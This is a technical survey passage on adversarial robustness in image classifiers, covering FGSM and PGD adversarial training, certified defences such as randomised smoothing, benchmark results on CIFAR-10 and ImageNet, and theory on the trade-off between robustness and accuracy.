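½ · L(θ, x, y) + ½ · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

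They recomputed the altered digits as the weights changed, so the attack always targeted the current version of the network. On MNIST, with ε at 0.25, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two control networks trained on random noise within the same limit still got 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples wrong, so seeing altered digits was not enough to produce this gain. When the adversarially trained network did make a mistake, its confidence was still high, averaging 81.4%.

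For a linear classifier with two labels, FGSM finds the worst case. In a deep network the gradient varies from place to place, but FGSM uses only the gradient at the original picture. Training against FGSM can therefore reach a low loss either by making the network robust or by making the loss curve so sharply near the training pictures that the gradient there no longer points towards the errors.

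*Ensemble Adversarial Training* found the second outcome in an Inception v3 network that Google researchers had trained on ImageNet with a one-step attack similar to FGSM. With changes of up to about 16 brightness levels, that attack caused errors on 26.6% of pictures, compared with 69.6% for an ordinary Inception v3. Adding a small random step before the gradient step raised the defended network's error rate to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps caused errors on only 58.3%, which means that close to the original picture, the network's gradient was less useful to an attacker than a random direction. The paper compares the result to reward hacking, because the training had lowered its loss by weakening the attack used to measure it.

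The paper's remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of its adversarial examples from other networks, trained beforehand and kept fixed. The network in training cannot influence those networks' gradients, so it cannot weaken their examples. The researchers tested an Inception ResNet v2 network with attacks transferred from three networks not used in its training. The worst of these attacks caused errors on 44.4% of pictures after ordinary training, 34.5% after one-step adversarial training and 27.0% after ensemble training. When the attacker had the network's weights, multi-step attacks and one-step attacks with a random start caused errors about as often after ensemble training as after one-step adversarial training.

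### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues started from a min-max objective and then looked for a way to train towards it. The objective is to find weights that minimise the average loss when each picture is changed by the worst perturbation δ from a permitted set S, here every change with an ℓ∞ size of at most ε. If this average is close to zero, hardly any picture has a permitted change that fools the network, whatever method an attacker uses. Earlier defences had mostly targeted particular attacks, so they gave no such assurance against new ones.

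The worst perturbation is hard to find because the loss has many separate peaks within S. Mądry's team searched for it with PGD:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)) )

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value up or down by α, according to the sign of its entry in the gradient.
4. Bring any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit. This is the operation Π.
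5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then train the network on the result.

On CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of 2 brightness levels, with ε at 8. A pixel value of 100 can therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 97 and the gradient always points upwards, it reaches 107 after five steps. The sixth would take it to 109, so Π returns it to 108, where it stays.

Choosing the weights requires the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to them. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, shows that this is the ordinary gradient at the worst picture, so once that picture is found, the network can train on it like any other. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because common network units have kinks and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

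To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum, the researchers ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in S, yet their final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, and that a network that resists PGD would therefore resist all such attacks. They compared this to modern cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing power.

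Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that a narrow, much higher peak in the loss could still exist where gradients don't lead to it. Yet in one version of their abstract, they promise a security guarantee against "any adversary". In the conference version, they promise protection against "a well-defined class of adversaries", which is closer to what they had shown. An exact solution to the min-max problem would justify the stronger wording, but no one can use PGD to prove that they have found one.

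### Network size and the first results

A robust network has to give the same label to every picture in a box around each training picture, so its decision boundaries need more complicated shapes than boundaries that only separate the training pictures. Mądry and colleagues found that very small MNIST networks trained with PGD gave every digit the same label, although the same designs learned to read digits accurately with ordinary training. As they doubled the networks' size, the worst-case loss fell. For CIFAR-10, they widened a standard network tenfold.

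The table shows how their MNIST network did with ε at 0.3.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |
| The same attack, computed on a separately trained copy | 95.7% |

An ordinary network scored 6.4% under FGSM alone, so the improvement was large. The gap between 93.2% and 89.3% also shows the limits of the evidence from random starts. Even when the peaks have similar heights, a slightly higher one can change the label. The longer search found errors that the shorter one had missed on about 4% of the digits.

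But MNIST is unusually easy to defend. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, and a change of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 or lower a white one only to 0.7. Rounding each pixel to the nearer extreme undoes both changes. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that this trick gives similar robustness without adversarial training. Photographs allow no comparable trick, and on CIFAR-10, with ε at 8 levels, the strongest attack cut accuracy to 45.8%. Mądry's team called that figure significant but "still far from satisfactory".

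The method also takes a lot of computation, since each weight update requires a search first. With the now-common ten PGD steps, an update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Researchers have therefore kept trying to make one-step training work, but it still tends to collapse partway through, when the network suddenly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks while still doing well against the one-step attack it trains on. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) starts from a fast method that collapses in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a small network averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. A multi-step method still scored higher,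 but it took several times as much computation.

### Bounds that no attack can beat

An attack can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as what it found. A certified defence approaches from the other side and computes a limit that the loss cannot exceed:

loss that an attack finds ≤ true worst loss ≤ certified bound

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter (2017) computed such a bound by enclosing the network's possible outputs in a simpler shape. As a picture varies within ε, the outputs themselves form a shape too irregular to search exactly, because the network's ReLU units turn negative numbers into zero. Wong and Kolter first worked out the range of inputs that each unit could receive. If the range included both negative and positive numbers, they let the unit's output lie anywhere in a triangle around its true graph. For a unit whose input runs from −1 to 1, an input of 0 really gives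 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5.

The resulting set of outputs is convex, so a search over it cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best, and it includes every output that the real network can produce. If the correct label scores highest throughout this larger set, the network classifies every permitted perturbation correctly. Wong and Kolter also found a fast way to compute a valid bound, using a calculation much like the one that produces gradients, and trained networks to make the bound small. On MNIST, with ε at 0.1, they proved that no attack could raise one network's test error above 5.8%.

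Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang (2018) instead bounded how steeply the gap between two labels' scores can change. If the correct label leads by 3 and the gap can change by at most 20 per unit of ε, a perturbation of 0.1 can reduce the lead by at most 2, so the correct label stays ahead. The steepest possible slope is hard to compute exactly, so they used a convex approximation that never understates it. For a network with one hidden layer, they guaranteed a test error of at most 35% at the same ε.

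Both bounds are loose because approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer, so a picture without a certificate may still be safe. The limit of 0.1 was only a third of the one Mądry's team had used, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* described formal guarantees for tasks as large as ImageNet as out of reach.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter got there in 2019 with randomised smoothing, which *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits them with establishing for certified ℓ2 robustness. They treated the network as a black box, so its size no longer mattered. To classify a picture, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability that the network gives this label to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with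 an ℓ2 length below R can change the answer, where

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the top label wins 90% of the time. The runner-up then has at most 10%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

The formula works because a perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. The shift does the most damage when the boundary between labels is straight and at right angles to it. Even then, a shift of length 0.3 lowers the winning label's share from 90% to only about 75%, and the share stays above half until the shift reaches 0.64. Earlier random defences had failed when attackers averaged over the randomness, but this guarantee applies to the average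 itself. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore name Cohen's work as an exception to their warning that random defences often only obstruct gradient attacks.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen's team estimated it by running the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, a lot of computing for one label. They accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius wrongly. On ImageNet, they certified correct answers for 49% of test pictures against perturbations of length up to 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each color value by about a third of a brightness level.

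Within its limits, a certificate ends the cycle of defence and attack, because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it applies to only one picture, one norm and one radius. The radius of 0.64 in the example above would not cover the usual CIFAR-10 attack, since changing all 3,072 values by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74. A certificate also shows only that the label stays the same, so a wrong label can be certified too. It does not cover changes outside the permitted set, such as adding a sticker or using a different photograph.

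### A worst case with no attacker

The min-max objective does not specify who chooses δ. Mądry and colleagues open with security examples such as malware detection and face recognition, but they trace the formula to Abraham Wald, a statistician who studied decisions under worst-case assumptions in the 1930s and 1940s. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had described adversarial training both as a game against an adversary and as a way to limit the average loss under random noise. The second description requires no opponent, because the loss at the worst point in a box is at least as high as the average over the box.

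The same objective therefore suits both a security engineer who expects an attack and a safety engineer who cannot tolerate a rare accident, but they would disagree about S. For security, S should contain what an attacker can submit, and for safety, what the system may encounter. Small ℓ∞ changes are a poor match for either. How far training on them helps with other kinds of change is a separate question.

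### Robust accuracy since 2017

The most-studied test is still CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. An early RobustBench leaderboard lists accuracy under attack as 44.04% for a network from Mądry's team and 0.00% for one with ordinary training. The later rows in this table come from the model list that Croce and colleagues maintain. The entries differ in several ways, so the first column gives only the most notable change.

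| What was new | Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 2017 | 44.04% |
| A loss that balances clean and robust accuracy | 2019 | 53.08% |
| Extra unlabelled pictures | 2019 | 59.53% |
| A much larger network, also with extra pictures | 2020 | 65.87% |
| Synthetic pictures from a better image generator | 2023 | 70.69% |
| More synthetic pictures, and a better match of network size to data | 2024 | 73.71% |

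Extra data made the biggest difference. The large network from 2020 scored 57.14% without extra images and 65.87% with them, a gain of almost nine points. A smaller network from the same paper scored 62.76% with extra images, so the larger size added about three points.

One published figure is higher than 73.71%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28% for MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after adversarial training, but Croce's list has 73.10% for the same model. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, RobustBench records that MeanSparse scored 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% once somebody adapted the attack to it. The higher CIFAR-10 figure probably also predates such a correction. None of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's study is later than 2024, so the record seems to have stood for two years. The best figure on CIFAR-100 is 42.66%.

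The record belongs to Bartoldson and colleagues, who also estimated how much further the present methods could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted the loss to a formula of this kind:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures. The fit showed that the previous record-holder was too large for its data. With the same computing budget, a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more pictures, reached 71.59%, about a point higher than the previous record-holder. The record itself took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

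Even with perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. This prediction extrapolates over a factor of nearly a billion and assumes the same training method and type of network throughout. It is stronger evidence that scaling alone can't practically reach human level than that 90% is a real ceiling.

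A small experiment offers some independent support for the ceiling. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy was 90.46%, assuming they would have got all the others right. In many of the pictures they missed, the attack had changed what the picture showed. Using GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team counted 727 pictures as invalid for this reason. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

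So part of the missing accuracy comes from a fault in the test, which still counts the original label as correct when it no longer fits the picture. Three judges from the research team are too few to measure that part exactly. The attack also targeted the network, not the judges, so 90% does not measure human robustness in the worst case. But the labels cannot explain the remaining gap of about 17 points on pictures that people can still read.

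Adversarial training may scale better for language models, at least by a less demanding standard. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computing adversarial training needed to reduce the success rate of one automated attack, which searches for text that makes a model err, to 10%. The amount grew more slowly than the computing used to train the models originally, so its share of that computing fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The study used simple classification tasks and a fixed attack, and a 10% success rate would still be far too high for anyone worried about a single catastrophic failure.

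## Does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarially trained networks misclassify more ordinary images than normally trained ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) by training one CIFAR-10 architecture against ℓ∞ perturbations of different sizes.

| ε, in brightness levels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the ordinary network |
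|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.20% | – | – |
| 2 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Mixing ordinary pictures into the training raised the last row's clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered its robust accuracy to 37.56%. On MNIST, robust training reduced clean accuracy much less, from 99.31% to 97.37% with ε at 0.3, and raised it very slightly with ε at 0.1.

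The 2013 and 2014 teams had found that training on adversarial examples made networks more accurate on ordinary digits. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained on only a few digits, where the altered copies served as extra data. As the training set grew, the benefit faded, and eventually the robust network became less accurate than the ordinary one.

More accurate networks also tend to be less robust when none of them has been defended. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ordinary ImageNet networks and found that smaller changes to an image tended to fool the more accurate ones. On the paper's fitted curve, the ℓ∞ change needed to fool a network is about two-thirds smaller at 80% accuracy than at 60%.

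### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

If d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

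An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature. This moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the classifier's accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only that feature remains 95% accurate under this attack.

A cleverer combination of the two kinds of feature does not escape the problem. Let p be the reliability of the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

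robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p at 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The proof considers inputs whose strong feature points to one label while the weak features look like those of the other. Without an attacker, this conflict occurs in the 5% of inputs where the strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassifies only 1% of inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four out of five conflicts. The attacker's shift gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have under the other label. Now 95% of inputs are in conflict, with the strong feature right, and the classifier cannot distinguish them from the natural conflicts. It still follows the weak features at least four times out of five, so it classifies at most a fifth of the 95% correctly, or 19% of all inputs.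 The other 5% don't raise this limit, because both kinds of feature point to the wrong label there.

The theorem applies to every possible classifier, and more training data would not help, because the proof already assumes full knowledge of the distribution. It does not establish whether photographs resemble this task. As a partial check, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. Researchers later called such weak but useful patterns non-robust features.

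### Gradients that people can read

"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" also reported an unexpected benefit of robust training. The paper includes images of the loss gradient, which show which pixels most affect a network's answer. These images looked like noise for ordinary networks, but followed the edges and shapes of the photographed object for adversarially trained ones.

Tsipras and colleagues then attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with changes of up to 32 brightness levels, eight times the limit used in training. The pictures that fooled an ordinary network looked like noisy versions of the originals, while many of those that fooled a robust network looked like members of another class. This is also some evidence against gradient masking, because following the robust network's gradients changed the pictures in ways people could recognize. Tsipras and colleagues attributed the resemblance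 to the choice of perturbations used in training. They argued that people ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them too has to rely on patterns closer to those that people use.

Readable gradients don't show that a network classifies images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of 21 robust ImageNet classifiers, makes this argument.

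### Too few examples

Another group, with several of the same members, had suggested a month earlier that robust networks might simply need more pictures. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form round clouds of points in d dimensions, with centres on opposite sides of the origin. They set the noise so that a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. For robust accuracy, the number of examples needed satisfies

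c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. For a fixed ε, the requirement therefore grows roughly with √d, whatever the learning method. For CIFAR-10 pictures, √d is about 55.

With few examples, a learner can estimate each coordinate of the centres only roughly, and its best estimates stay close to zero. Thousands of these rough estimates together still separate the classes well. But if every estimate is smaller than ε, an attacker can cancel them all by shifting each coordinate by the estimated amount, and the learner can no longer tell the classes apart. More examples bring the estimates closer to the true values, until they are too large for a shift of ε to cancel.

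Experiments gave similar results. Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that resisted attacks on nearly all its training pictures but on only 47% of the test pictures. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographed house-number digits, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training pictures than robust accuracy did.

This trade-off disappears with enough data, unlike the one Tsipras's team described, and the data need not have labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in Schmidt's model unlabelled examples can supply all the extra data that robustness requires. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled pictures raised robust accuracy more than 5 percentage points above the previous best. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled pictures gave over 95%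 of the improvement expected from the same number of labelled ones.

### TRADES

A network can fail on an attacked picture for two reasons. It may have misread the picture to begin with, or it may have read it correctly with the boundary to another label less than ε away. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote this as

robust error = natural error + boundary error

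and gave an example in which the two parts conflict completely. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between negative and positive in strips of width ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

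minimise over θ the average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output for the original picture and x′ is any picture within ε of it. The first term penalizes wrong answers on ordinary pictures. The second penalizes differences between the network's outputs for x and x′, which pushes the decision boundary away from the pictures. It doesn't use the true label, so it also works on unlabelled pictures. Raising 1/λ gives robustness more weight. On a CIFAR-10 network, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

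On the larger design that Mądry's team had used, TRADES reached 56.61% robust accuracy and 84.92% clean accuracy, compared with 95.29% clean accuracy after ordinary training. TRADES lets a designer choose how much clean accuracy to trade for robustness, but the decomposition alone doesn't show whether the trade-off is necessary, because both errors could be zero if the classes were far enough apart.

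### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance from each picture in four collections to the nearest training picture with a different label. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set differed by 0.212 in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 54 brightness levels, while the usual attack changes each pixel by at most 8. The smallest distance in the other collections was also more than twice the usual ε, after they set aside a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

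If any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. A picture changed by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from any other, so its label stays the same. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They pointed out that the classes overlap in the task of Tsipras's team, and that the team's theorem requires an attack at least as large as the distance between the means of the weak features.

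They acknowledged that they had measured finite collections, while their theorem is about all the pictures that could occur. The difference matters a great deal in the task that Tsipras's team used. In a sample of 50,000 examples from that task, with 10,000 weak features each, any two examples with opposite labels will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attacker changes each feature by only 0.06. The sample would easily pass the separation test, although no classifier for the task can be both accurate and robust. In high dimensions, wide gaps between sampled examples are therefore weak evidence that the underlying classes are separate.

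Even separate classes may be hard to learn robustly. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) shows that a network of reasonable size can fit separated training data robustly. But if separation is the only assumption, guaranteeing low robust error on new data requires a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of input values.

Yang and colleagues make a stronger case that current methods fall short of what is possible. When they added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, to TRADES on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy rose slightly. Since both improved at once, an unavoidable trade-off cannot fully explain the earlier scores.

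### Later evidence

Larger models and more data have since narrowed the gap. The record CIFAR-10 network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Its accuracy on clean pictures is 93.68%, six points higher than that of the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues. But the record network was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures, which might also have made an ordinary network more accurate.

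In 2026 Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design. The robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, for attacks of 8, 8 and 4 levels respectively. Robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. The best accuracy among ordinary networks rose from 87.5% to 91.0% over the same years. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

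Recent theory supports both sides, depending on what it assumes about the data. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved that if classifiers can be arbitrarily complicated, the boundary of the best robust classifier lies close to that of the most accurate one. The distance between them is at most proportional to ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. This follows Nakkiran's suggestion that the trade-off comes from classifiers that are too simple. But even a small gap between the boundaries can reduce accuracy if many pictures lie in it. The version of the theorem for finite data also needs an impossible number of examples. For MNIST with ε at 0.1, that number has more than a thousand digits. The theorem does not cover the task of Tsipras's team, because the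 strong feature in that task takes only two values. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that for another family of problems, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in the simplest case.

For photographs, the evidence suggests that much of the measured gap comes from limited data and imperfect methods, because more data and better methods have reduced it. Nobody has shown that the whole gap comes from these causes. Some of the altered pictures that fooled Bartoldson's network also fooled most of the human judges. If pictures like these also occur naturally, a small part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy is inherent when ε is 8 levels.

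### What the cost means in practice

We can apply Goodfellow's break-even formula to these figures if we assume that an ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong. The TRADES network loses 10.4 points of accuracy on clean pictures and gains 56.6 on attacked ones, so it makes fewer errors overall once attackers supply more than about 15% of inputs. For Bartoldson's network, compared with an ordinary one with 96% clean accuracy, the threshold is about 3%. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that attackers keep within ε, so it leaves out the test set attack.

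For someone worried about accidents, the loss of accuracy is harder to justify. Going from 95.29% to 84.92% clean accuracy triples the number of ordinary errors, and a car passes far more ordinary street signs than altered ones. Yang and colleagues expected designers facing such a choice to be tempted to give up robustness. Robustness could still be worthwhile if it prevents catastrophic errors and adds only harmless ones, but average accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

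The cause of the trade-off also affects what either engineer should do. If the cause is too few pictures or poor training methods, they can pay for more pictures and better training. If the useful patterns in camera images are fragile, better training will not recover the lost accuracy, and they would need another source of information, such as a map of known stop signs.

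## Are adversarial examples bugs or features of the data?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that photographs contain useful but fragile patterns, and that networks are vulnerable because they learn these patterns. Researchers had previously mostly blamed the networks, the training or the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

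### Linearity and tilted boundaries

The best-known explanation was still Goodfellow's, in which many tiny changes add up because networks are nearly linear. Ilyas and colleagues thought it incomplete because some adversarial examples lie where the network is far from linear, and because less linear classifiers had not proved more robust. Tanay and Griffin had already objected, in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), that linear classifiers are not vulnerable to adversarial examples on some kinds of images.

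Their own explanation was that ordinary pictures fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pictures. A decision boundary can cross the sheet in the right place and still tilt so far that it lies close to the rest of the sheet.

In an invented example, each input has two coordinates. The first, x₁, is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second, x₂, is always within 0.001 of zero. The sign of the score x₁ + 100·x₂ classifies every such input correctly, because the second term never exceeds 0.1 in size. But lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.01 reverses the label the classifier gives to an input at (1, 0), whereas a classifier that used only x₁ would still label that input correctly after any change smaller than 1.

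On this account, adversarial examples result from overfitting, and a stronger penalty on large weights should reduce them. Kim, Seo and Jeon conjectured in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) that adversarial training straightens the decision boundary. The gradient would then point along the manifold of real images, which might be why people can interpret the gradients of robust networks.

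### Two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), first called "Adversarial Spheres", Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The classifier has to determine which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3.

"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network that was trained on 50 million points and made no mistakes on 20 million more. Yet PGD found errors on the spheres themselves, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

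The researchers proved that any classifier for this task with accuracy p on the inner sphere has errors nearby. In n dimensions, approximately,

average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

The errors are as far as possible from a typical point on the sphere when they form a single cap around one pole. In three dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins 0.98 of the way from the centre to the pole. In 500 dimensions it begins at about 0.10, because nearly all of the sphere's surface is close to the equator, so most points are near the cap. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000. Sixty trained networks of three very different designs all came close to this limit.

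One of the network designs has an ellipsoid as its boundary and makes no errors if all 500 of the ellipsoid's coefficients fall within a certain range. Training on unlimited data produced such a solution. After training on a million examples, the network still made no errors on 20 million test points, even though most of its coefficients were outside that range (the paper gives both 325 and 394), because the wrong coefficients average out on a typical point. When the researchers started the network from a perfect solution, further training lowered the average loss and produced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps.

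Geometry limits robustness less for real images than for the spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from them. The errors of an ordinary network with a similar error rate were only 1.3 away, so geometry alone did not force them to be that close. Researchers have also trained fairly robust networks on standard datasets, so geometry does not rule such networks out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that geometry alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice.

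### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation:

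average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

In the artificial task from "Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy", by several of the same researchers, the strong feature is robustly useful and the average of the weak ones is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training favours the weak features because it optimises for correlation with the label, without accounting for attacks.

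### Keeping only the robust features

The researchers used an adversarially trained network as a filter because nobody can list a photograph's features and delete the fragile ones. The network bases its decision on a list of numbers, g(x), produced by its last layer before the answer.

1. Take a training picture x, such as a dog, and a second training picture chosen at random.
2. Adjust the pixels of the second picture until its list of numbers is close to g(x).
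3. Label the result "dog".
4. Do this for the whole training set, then train a new network on the results in the ordinary way.

The second picture is unrelated to the label, so what remains of it should not help to predict "dog", but the features that the robust network uses still help. As a control, the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures.

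| Training | Clean | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, pictures filtered by the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, pictures filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was never trained on attacks, yet it resisted many of them. Ordinary training can therefore produce a network with some robustness, depending on the training pictures. This is not an easy way to get robustness, because making the filter required adversarial training and the new network was much less robust than the filter.

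### Learning from wrong labels

The better-known experiment tests whether fragile features are useful by themselves.

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training picture, choose a wrong label t.
3. Use PGD to alter the picture slightly until the network answers t.
4. Attach the label t to the altered picture.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

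For CIFAR-10, the researchers limited the change to each image to an ℓ2 length of 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness levels per value if the change is spread evenly. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. The researchers chose the wrong labels at random in one version and shifted every class to the next in the other, so that every bird was labelled "cat" and every deer "dog".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals, nine groups |
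|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person who learned from the shifted set would call birds cats and get nearly every test picture wrong. The network trained on it was right 43.7% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing, and gave the shifted label only 16.2% of the time. It had apparently relied more on the faint change towards "cat" than on the plainly visible bird.

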